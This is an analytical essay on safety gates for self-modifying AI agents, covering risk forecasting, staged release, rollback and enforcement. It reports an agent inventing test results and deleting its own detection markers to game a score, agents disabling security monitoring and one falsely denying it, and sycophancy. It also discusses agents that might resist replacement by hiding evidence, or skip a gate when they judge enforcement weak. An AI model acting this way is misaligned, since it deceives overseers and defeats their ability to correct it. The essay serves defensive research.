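The most dangerous error for a gate on an agent's changes to itself is estimating the probability of a harm as zero when it isn't. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that existing estimators can return zero for the rarest events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that importance sampling is likely to do this when inputs that cause failure are hard to find. It proposes instead fitting a statistical model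 to the network's internal activity and using that model to calculate the probability of failure. This method doesn't require an example of failure, but the fitted model has to be accurate for extreme values that nobody has observed.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A model that answers a query safely once can give a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, even if none has appeared. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the risk across many more queries.

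Their method relies on a regularity in extreme values. If q is the highest probability expected among n queries, −ln q tends to shrink by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Then −ln q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast continues the pattern:

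| Number of queries | −ln q | Chance that the riskiest query causes harm each time someone asks it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test. They tested this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A gate that used these forecasts would need a safety margin because many of them underestimate the risk.

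Researchers have also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but such answers may not reflect what an agent does when it can act freely.

The measurements can take a lot of computation. For some harms, the researchers could directly calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence. To estimate the probability of the harm in any wording, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers per query, so 1,000 queries would require at least 100,000 answers. For an agent, each answer might be a long task with many tool calls.

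Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the original sample, and they assumed that future queries would resemble those in the test. Attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and users may find new uses for it. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, so clean results can overstate safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats this problem as a limit on what any combination of tests can reveal. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the riskiest queries from real users after release, when a rising trend could give warning before the first harm.

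## Staged release and rollback

A candidate can pass every test and still do harm once it starts real work, because no test set covers everything users will ask for. A *staged release* gives the candidate a growing share of real work, with a check before each increase. The operator gets evidence from real tasks, and a bad candidate has fewer chances to do harm before someone withdraws it.

### From shadow running to full use

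A release can begin with very little risk through *shadow running*, in which the candidate gets copies of real tasks and records what it would do while the incumbent does the work. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this on a simulated robot that received new versions of its skills over six rounds. Shadow running revealed 40% of the regressions that tests in an isolated environment had missed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting with shadow running in most safety-critical networks, before a new version controls any real traffic.

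However, shadow running can't show how a candidate would behave far into a long task. If the candidate asks the user a question where the incumbent acted, nobody answers it, so the candidate's later steps remain unknown. Observing those steps eventually requires giving the candidate real work.

| Stage | What the operator measures | What stops the release | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
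| Shadow running | actions the candidate proposes, next to those the incumbent takes | a proposal that breaks a fixed limit, such as an unauthorised payment | enough tasks reviewed, and every important difference explained |
| Small share of real work, often 1% | harms, errors and unusual use of tools | a serious harm, or a clear rise in any of these | a harm rate low enough to bear on the larger share |
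| Growing shares | the same, plus task success and rarer harms | the same, or total harm reaching its limit | enough data to rule out the smallest loss that matters |
| Full use | harms, complaints and changes in the tasks | the same | no further stage, but the incumbent stays ready to return |

In a *canary* release, software engineers first release a change to a small share of users or traffic. For agents, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic rollback after alerts about leaked data or abnormal patterns of tool calls.

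*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a typical timetable at Uber. On the first day, a random 1% of users get the new version and another random 1% keep the old one as a comparison group. The other 98% also keep the old version but are left out of the analysis. Both groups then grow to 5%, 20% and 50% of users each, and on the fifth day everyone gets the new version.

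The groups must be the same size at each stage because tasks may be harder on some days than on others. Suppose the candidate handles 1% of Monday's tasks and 50% of Tuesday's, the comparison group stays at 1%, and Tuesday's tasks are harder. The candidate could then do better than the incumbent on both days and still look worse when the operator combines the two days' results. The groups must also be chosen at random, because a candidate that did well in two cities, or with volunteers, may do badly elsewhere.

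The candidate must stay the same throughout the staged release. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) observes that an updated product should technically start a new release from the beginning, though companies do this only for significant changes. If an agent kept rewriting its notes or instructions during the release, the early stages would not have tested the version that reached full use.

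### What each stage risks and reveals

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and a candidate does harm on 1 in 1,000. The operator gives the candidate 100 tasks on the first day, 1,000 on the second and 10,000 on the third, reviews the results each evening, and stops the release if the candidate has done any harm.

| Day | Tasks | Expected harms | Chance of at least one harm | Chance that the release gets this far |
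|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 90% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | 33% |
| 4, full use | 100,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 0.002% |

If each day's expected harms are weighted by the chance that the staged release reaches that day, the total is about 4.3. Immediate full release would cause about 100 harms on the first day alone.

How much harm a staged release prevents depends on how long harms take to appear. If the operator could notice each harm instantly and stop the candidate, a staged release and an immediate full release would both end after one harm. If harms took a week to appear, a rollout shorter than a week would reach full use before anyone knew about the first one. Each stage should therefore last longer than harms usually take to appear.

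The schedule is much less likely to catch rarer harms. A candidate that does harm on 1 in 10,000 tasks has a one-in-three chance of completing all three days without doing any. By the rule of three, 10,000 tasks without harm show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

If 1 in 10,000 is an acceptable rate, stopping after a single harm is also too strict, since it would reject two-thirds of acceptable candidates. The operator could allow up to three harms on the third day. An acceptable candidate would then pass 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 1% of the time. But if even one harm would be intolerable, the first 100 tasks already carry a 10% risk, so no schedule of real work is cautious enough.

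### Letting a rule set the pace

An operator who watches the results continuously needs a test that allows repeated checking, such as an e-process. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe such a test at Netflix. It compares the whole range of results under each version, because an average can hide a problem. If a new version made films start slightly faster for most viewers and much slower for a few, the average delay might not change.

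The test computes an uncertainty band around each version's distribution of results, and the bands narrow as data arrive. If the bands separate and show that the new version is worse, the release stops. If they become narrow enough to show that any difference is below a chosen tolerance, the new version passes. The bands remain valid throughout the test, so the results can be checked at any time and the chance of a wrong conclusion still stays below a limit set in advance.

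In one case, the test took about 65 seconds to detect slower starts. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped films from playing. Netflix's earlier tests, which allowed only one look at the data, would have taken 30 minutes or more. For events such as successful starts, the guarantee assumes that the pattern of gaps between events stays stable. Lindon and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a test lasting seconds but doubtful for a long one.

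Most agents produce results far more slowly than Netflix. Under the paper's formula, a test at the 5% level with a tolerance of 10 percentage points needs at most about 13,000 results from each version. A tolerance of 1 point may require 1.3 million. A rise in unauthorised payments from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000 is a change of 0.09 points, so even the stricter test could pass it as negligible.

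The absence of an alarm may also mean that there is too little data. Zhao and colleagues therefore use one rule to decide when to stop and another to decide how fast to expand. They stop the release with a variant of Wald's sequential test, corrected for the fact that one user's sessions resemble each other. Without that correction, false alarms exceeded the intended 5%. They compared three ways of setting the pace:

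- a fixed timetable
- enough users at each stage to detect a loss of a chosen size
- the largest group for which the chance of exceeding a loss limit is at most 10%.

They tested these on data from a real release, adding an artificial loss of about 5% in half of the tests. Each figure comes from 200 trials.

| How the rule sets the pace | Hours to detect the loss | Hours to full release when there was no loss | Trials with a loss that exceeded the limit |
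|---|---|---|---|
| Slow timetable | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fast timetable | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Ability to detect a loss | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk of exceeding the limit | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based rule was the fastest, and its 12% is consistent with the intended 10%. The slow timetable was just as safe. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a timetable because it is simple and gives developers more control.

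Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, offer a guarantee for the whole release. The operator sets a budget B for the total extra harm compared with the old version, and a probability δ. The method ensures that

probability that the extra harm stays within B ≥ 1 − δ

It works as follows:

1. Divide δ among the stages. With ten stages and δ = 5%, each stage gets about 0.5%.
2. After each stage, update the estimates of the candidate's effect and of the budget already spent.
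3. Give the candidate the largest group, up to half of the users, for which the chance of overspending is within the stage's share of δ. If no group is small enough, give it no users.

The budget determines how many tasks the next stage can include. As a simplified example, suppose the operator can bear ten harms in total, allows a 1% chance of exceeding that number in the next stage, and knows that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 tasks. The next stage can include roughly 4,800 tasks, or only about 2,900 if three harms have already happened. The full method also allows for uncertainty about the rate.

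The proof assumes that results follow bell curves and that one user's result doesn't affect another's. In 5,000 simulated releases with δ = 5%, the method exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, even when the results were pass-or-fail or had extreme values. It failed to control the risk when the effect got worse at every stage, because it predicts each stage from earlier ones. This could happen to an agent if attackers gradually learned to exploit it, or if harmful notes built up in its memory.

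The method can use results from earlier stages to estimate variability, but if a harm is so rare that nobody has seen it yet, that estimate is zero. The rule would then treat the candidate as certainly harmless and release it straight to half of all users. The operator should instead set a cautious estimate by hand.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A staged release can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version reached the public.

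The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing three employees, that the team responsible for the model's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

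The update had good test results, but the testers had doubts about it. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

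A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because people often like being flattered. A slower rollout might have helped, since complaints began as soon as the update was public, but the update reached everyone in about a day.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the metrics look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an extra trial stage in which volunteers would give direct feedback on some updates. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

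### Undoing changes that did not pay off

An agent can also judge changes by what happens over the rest of its life. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe an agent that adopts changes freely but can later undo any of them. At each checkpoint, it records the time and its total reward so far. When it changes itself, it saves the parts it replaces. At the next check, it does the following:

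1. Calculate the average reward per day since the latest checkpoint.
2. Calculate the same average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start if there is none.
3. If the more recent average is higher, keep the changes and add a new checkpoint.
4. Otherwise, undo every change made since the latest checkpoint, delete that checkpoint, and repeat the comparison one step further back.

Suppose an agent solves 8,000 tasks in its first 100 days and then makes change A. It solves 8,500 in the next 100 days, makes change B, and solves 8,200 in the 100 days after that. On day 300, the agent undoes B because it has averaged 82 tasks a day since B, which is less than the 83.5 it has averaged since A. It keeps A because 83.5 is higher than its lifetime average of 82.3.

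The changes that survive a check always satisfy

average since the start < average since the first surviving checkpoint < … < average since the latest one

The method credits an early change with the later improvements it made possible, which a test of one change at a time would miss. It also needs no model of the environment. In his summary *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) calls it "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered".

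The success-story algorithm compares the agent only with its own past, though. If tasks become easier after a useless change, the agent keeps it, and if they become harder after a good change, the agent may undo it. A staged release avoids this because the old and new versions work at the same time. The algorithm also places no limit on the harm a change can do before the next check, and a change that raises reward survives even if it makes the agent less safe. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm can't guarantee steadily rising reward or predict how fast an agent will improve.

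### When rollback fails

Rollback restores an agent's configuration but can't reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world, as Lonkar (2026) notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. A bank may refuse to return a payment, and nobody can unsend an email that contains private data.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that records how to undo each kind of change. The platform can adopt edits to instructions, tool descriptions and skills without human approval, because restoring the old text undoes them. But even an easily reversed edit can lead the agent to make an irreversible payment. To decide which edits are safe to automate, the operator also has to consider what the agent can do while an edit is in force.

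Data can also make rollback harder. A candidate might convert the agent's memory to a format the incumbent can't read, delete notes the incumbent needs, or leave harmful notes that the incumbent follows once restored. *Exo* (2026), a design for agents that edit their own code while running, therefore restores code, stored data and the working environment separately. It adds to the agent's history without overwriting it, so the agent can return to an earlier point and keep a record of what went wrong.

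Rollback can fail. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) points out that if a trial crashes, a simple system may report the failure but leave the trial version active. It solves this by restoring the old version before reporting the error. In the robot experiments by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where a new version's behaviour drifted after activation. Operators should therefore test rollback before they need it.

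A candidate might also act to stay installed. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent judges the future by its current goals, so it would count being replaced by a version with different goals as a loss. It could delay the check, hide the evidence or damage the saved copy. The success-story algorithm lets the agent's current policy decide when checks take place so that the policy can learn to wait for slow rewards, but a bad policy could use this to postpone its own removal.

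### Checking the version that stays

Every gate described so far keeps the incumbent when it rejects a candidate. This is safe only if the incumbent is still safe, which it may not be if conditions have changed.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that carry out actions only with permission. The starting program checked permission before every action. Some edited versions saved time by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changed. These versions passed all the original tests. The researchers then added a rule that let someone higher up withdraw permission without changing the token. The faster programs kept acting after permission was withdrawn, while the starting program still behaved correctly.

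The researchers ran 48 such histories with existing software for evolving programs. When the system chose a program by its old test scores, it kept an unsafe one in 22 histories, although a correct alternative was in storage each time. When the system retested the stored programs under the new rule, all 48 choices passed. Six of the 48 still acted without permission on new combinations of events, so retesting caught only the failures that the tests covered.

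A separate experiment examined what happens when a gate rejects every proposal. The rules had not changed, but the incumbent programs were already failing their tests. Two language models each tried to repair 42 of these programs, making two proposals for each. In 14 of the 84 attempts, both proposals failed. Keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running in all 14, while restoring the starting program made all 14 safe.

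Together, these results suggest that a gate should test the current version as well as the candidate whenever conditions change. If both fail, Zhang and colleagues propose *validated rollback*, which restores an older version only if it passes the current tests. If no version passes, the agent pauses. In one of their experiments, a change in the rules made every stored program invalid, including the starting one, so pausing was the only safe choice.

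The GPT-4o rollback shows why the older version needs a test too. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, the fault that had prompted the rollback.

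Validated rollback did not prevent useful improvement in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Their main comparison ended with fully correct programs that needed, on average, over 43% fewer resources to run than the starting ones, not counting the resources used for testing. The experiments used small programs, correct tests and a starting version known to be safe, which few operators can count on. Pausing also stops the agent's work, so an operator needs another way to handle urgent tasks.

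## Enforcing the rule on an agent that can rewrite itself

Every guarantee so far assumes that the gate runs as designed. An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the tests, the record of past decisions or the gate itself, and then it could get any candidate accepted. To enforce the rule, the operator has to prevent five things.

| What the agent must not do | What goes wrong if it can | Mechanism |
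|---|---|---|
| change the evaluator or the data it reads | scores no longer describe behaviour | a protected evaluator that keeps its own logs |
| judge its own candidates or see the certification data | candidates fit the judge or the test items | a separate judge that reports only its decision |
| reset the error budget | it can retry until a bad candidate passes by luck | a permanent record, with an entry before each test opens |
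| pass off an untested version as a tested one | the evidence describes a different version | signed versions matched to their certificates |
| install a version itself | it can skip the gate | install rights held by another program or a person |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. It uses programming tests instead of the proofs in Schmidhuber's design. In each round, the system picks an earlier version from an archive. That version studies logs of its own test runs, chooses a feature to add and writes it into a copy of its code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The language model inside the agent never changes, and the agent can't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

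After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, compared with 20% at the start. A second run, on the multi-language exercises of Polyglot, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Much of the gain carried over to other tasks and to another model. The version developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which its search had never used. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model.

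Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench version scored lower than their own parents. A gate that allowed only improvements would have blocked both. A system can avoid this by letting the search keep weak versions in an isolated environment and using the gate only to decide which version does real work.

The agent also produced false test records. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run any. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later read such logs and wrongly concluded that its changes had passed.

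The researchers then asked the system to fix this fault. They made the agent's code print markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version tried three tasks and could score up to 2 points, with up to 1 for avoiding imitations and up to 1 for using real tools throughout.

One version scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had removed the code that printed the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check found no imitations even though the fault remained.

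The researchers found the deletion because the archive keeps every code change and its parent version. The deletion looked like routine tidying, with a code comment about using a "structured format" in place of text markers. A stricter statistical test would not have caught it, because this version really did score higher.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

The researchers hid the checking code from the agent, and found that cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough, because the check relied on markers printed by code that the agent could edit. A protected evaluator therefore needs its own source of information. For example, the isolated environment that runs the tools could keep a list of every call, which no edit to the agent would affect. The evaluator should also treat missing data as a failure, so that deleting the markers would have given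 the agent a score of zero.

The proposer and the judge should be separate and use separate tests. In Sengupta's software-repair agent, the model writes its own tests from the description of a bug and uses them to guide its search for a repair. A self-written test counts only if the unrepaired code fails it, which excludes tests that anything would pass. A hidden grader measures the final result but never guides the search. Similarly, the agents in Das and colleagues' simulated assistant received feedback on whether they had completed a task, but never received their safety scores. Telling the proposer only whether a change was accepted still reveals a little about the judge's test, so the error budget has to allow for it.

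The record of tests must survive rollback as well as the crashes and restarts that Wu and colleagues plan for. If restoring last week's agent also restored last week's record, the agent would get back the budget it had used since then. The record must therefore be stored separately from anything that rollback restores.

A certificate also has to identify exactly what the gate tested. A *hash* is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. The gate can compute a hash of the whole candidate and sign it with a digital key that the agent doesn't have. The certificate also needs the incumbent's hash, because the incumbent may be replaced during the test. Suppose a candidate scores 85% and version 7 scores 80%, but during the test the gate accepts another change, which produces a version 8 that scores 88%. The certificate is still true, but installing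 the candidate would lower the score by 3 points. Merging the two changes would create an untested version.

Finally, only a small separate program should be able to install changes. It checks the signature, both hashes and the entry in the record, and then installs the change. The agent has no permission to write to the files it runs from, so it can propose a change but not install it. The program can be short enough for people to review line by line, which they cannot do with a language model's weights.

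### What the gate has to cover

A hash protects only the parts it includes. An operator might include the weights and code but leave out the agent's memory, since notes change all the time. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues, shows why this is dangerous. A coding agent spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising what had worked, with no change to its weights. Before it had these notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

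The decline can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. A gate that tested the agent only every hundred rounds would have missed the damage as it happened.

Changes to the way an agent organises its work can have a similar effect. An automatic optimiser replaced a single attempt at each programming task with three attempts and a step that picked the best. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful.

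Agents also create tools that are safe in one task and unsafe in another. Across eight language models, agents that could build a tool for a harmless task and reuse it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Without a comparison to agents that kept no tools, this figure shows that the agents often acted unsafely, but not that keeping tools made them less safe.

The pattern is steadier in training. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that models from three families refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first and about 70–75% after 500 steps of unconstrained self-evolution, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a decline over as many as 800 steps even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. The main cause was experience of carrying out tasks, which seems to have made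 the agents more willing to act on any request.

Simple fixes recovered only part of the lost safety. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a warning to the step that picked the best answer raised another system's refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Further safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score by about 3 points, still short of its original level. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, adding examples of refusals to an agent's experience also reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agent then refused harmless requests too.

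These systems chose changes for task performance, with no enforced limit on safety losses. Their results show what a gate has to prevent, but not whether it would succeed. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* leaves open whether an agent can preserve a safety property over many cycles without human involvement.

Testing every note separately would be impractical, because an agent may write hundreds a day and a single test can require thousands of tasks. The operator could hold new notes back and test them together each night, though the agent would then learn more slowly. The operator could also limit what notes can affect, for instance by keeping permission checks in code that never reads the agent's memory.

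### Agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents doing ordinary programming work had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while working on a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The other agent was moving a program to a new system. It removed the connection to the monitor so that the program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

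Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and both interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says this may be "benign" over-persistence, but it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. OpenAI is making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring.

Neither agent was trying to improve itself, but a self-modifying agent could remove its gate in the same way. If the gate's code is in the same project as the agent's, the agent might take "simplify this code" or "match the reference version" as permission to remove the gate. An agent told to leave the gate alone still has to interpret that instruction alongside the others. If the agent's account has no permission to change the gate, whether the gate stays in place doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions.

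The false denial also shows why an agent's own report can't be evidence that the gate is intact. The installer could instead require a fresh signed signal from the monitor and pause the agent if the signal stops. An agent's reasoning may give earlier warning, since both of these agents weighed the question before acting. Das and colleagues found that a monitor reading agents' reasoning could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms, but this works only while agents keep revealing such thoughts.

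### Whether an agent would keep the rule by choice

An agent that shares its operator's goals has a good reason to keep the gate, because testing on fresh data guards against overrating the candidate change that looks best.

An agent has less reason to follow the rule when it trusts its own judgment over the gate. Take the payment change from the expected-value section, which has a 99.5% chance of being good. The agent estimates that adopting it is worth 0.5G, but the gate requires more evidence. Suppose the agent would lose 2G if it were caught skipping the gate. If it expects a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 0.4G, so skipping the gate gains it 0.1G. At a 30% chance, the expected penalty is 0.6G and the agent complies. An agent that reasons this way follows the rule only while it expects enforcement to work.

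The conflict is deeper if the gate protects something the agent doesn't value, since the agent then counts correction as a loss. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a way to resist that is hard to notice. The agent might change its learning rule to give less weight to people's feedback but the same weight to task reward. Its behaviour on familiar tests could stay the same while each new correction had less effect.

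This can also happen without any such motive. If ignoring feedback raises the task score slightly, a gate based only on that score will select versions that ignore feedback. The paper's evidence for this is a small artificial study, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real agents.

To test whether a candidate is harder to correct than the incumbent, a gate can give copies of both the same batch of corrections and measure how much each one changes. If the corrections cut unauthorised actions from 1% to 0.2% in the incumbent but only to 0.8% in the candidate, the candidate is harder to correct, even though both started at the same rate. The paper also proposes reserving some of the agent's capacity to learn for future corrections, so that ordinary optimisation can't use it up.

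### Fixed evaluators and evolving ones

If the evaluator never changes, every version of the agent faces the same standard, so the operator can compare scores from the first day with scores from the last. But agents gradually learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Some work, such as writing a scientific paper, also has no fixed test that can score it directly.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator improve along with the agents. The method works in periods:

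1. One evaluator, itself an AI agent, stays frozen for the whole period and grades every other agent's work.
2. Meanwhile, the system creates rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels.
3. At the end of the period, the best rival takes over if its cautious score is higher than the current evaluator's. Ties keep the current one.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and re-scores agents as it needs them.

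The cautious score is a low estimate of accuracy that accounts for the number of examples tried. An evaluator right on 8 of 10 examples scores about 53%, while one right on 80 of 100 scores about 73%. This makes it hard for a new evaluator to replace a well-tested one after a few lucky results.

On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best agent from this search solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% when the evaluator stayed fixed. In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers, up from 21.8%, for about the same amount of search. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, and without it the share rose from about 26% to 42%. The reviewers also disagreed with each other. One accepted 1% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator search and another accepted 64%, so an agent's apparent quality depends heavily on who judges it.

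The clearest benefit of letting the gate change was that it corrected a bias that a fixed gate would have kept. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that outgoing reviewers had wrongly favoured and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and was 80% accurate on the labelled papers. Some rival reviewers were more accurate but too lenient.

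In the same experiments, 83% of the accepted code changes in the DeepSWE run and 90% in the Polyglot run altered code that the programmer and its reviewer shared. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage, because one edit can improve both. In a safety gate, shared code is also a risk. It makes the judge less independent of the proposer, since one edit could cause both to miss the same errors.

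Second, evaluators can get worse through small steps. Iacob and colleagues prove that if measured accuracy is always within η of true accuracy, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the evaluator it replaces. If η is 3 percentage points, an evaluator that is right 80% of the time could be replaced by one that is right 74% of the time. If the system measures both evaluators again at each replacement, two more replacements could lower accuracy to 62%. This is bio-creep in the evaluator, and the remedy is again to compare each replacement with the first or best evaluator as well as the latest.

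The Red Queen design still depends on labelled examples and on scoring and search software that agents can't change. An operator could similarly let evaluators evolve to guide the search, but use a fixed gate to decide what to install. The labelled examples would limit what this setup can catch, because an evaluator could lose its ability to spot a harm that none of them contains, and its score would stay the same.

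### Who approves a change to the gate

The simplest policy is never to change the gate. It suits an agent with a narrow job and a stable environment, but it fails when tasks change, test items leak or someone finds an error in the scoring.

An automatic rule can safely approve one kind of change, adding a test while keeping all the old ones. A candidate must then pass both the old gate and the new test, so the chance of a false acceptance can't rise. Adding tests reduces power, however. If each test passes a good candidate 80% of the time and the tests are independent, the candidate passes two tests 64% of the time and three tests 51% of the time. An agent could also propose a test that every correction to its goals would fail, so new tests should never be able to block a rollback or a correction that people have ordered.

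If a change removes a test, loosens a limit or replaces the evaluator, the new gate may accept candidates that the old one would have stopped. Wu and colleagues require a separate justification for such changes, and raising the required confidence from 95% to 99% does not replace it. The new gate must also use only what remains of the old gate's error budget. If each new gate had its own 5% budget, ten changes would raise the total allowance from 5% to 55%.

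People outside the agent's control are the natural choice to approve such changes. They can use the permanent record to test both the old and new gates on past candidates whose effects are now known, including the worst ones. By the rule of three, a new gate has to reject about 60 known bad candidates without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it would accept fewer than 5% of similar ones. This replay matters more than reading the code, because a busy reviewer could easily have approved the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers.

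### Enforcement from outside

An operator under commercial pressure may relax its own requirements for adopting changes, so some limits have to come from outside the company. US regulation of medical devices is a working model. In December 2022, Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

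In its December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the agency asks the maker to describe the planned changes, explain how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each change, and assess the risks of the changes separately and together. The plan sets the pass marks in advance, and the maker doesn't release a change that misses them. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application, as does a change to the plan itself, so the company runs the gate but generally can't rewrite it alone.

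The law also guards against bio-creep between products. Makers of many US devices can get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. They must compare the new device with the version of the existing one that the agency originally cleared or approved, not with a version changed under a plan.

This approach doesn't transfer directly to general-purpose agents. A device that reads scans has a defined use and a measurable error rate, while an agent may face almost any task. The approach also relies on the maker to do the testing, so it depends on honest records and inspections.

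The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies a similar idea to high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it for the first assessment, it doesn't count as a substantial modification and so doesn't require another assessment.

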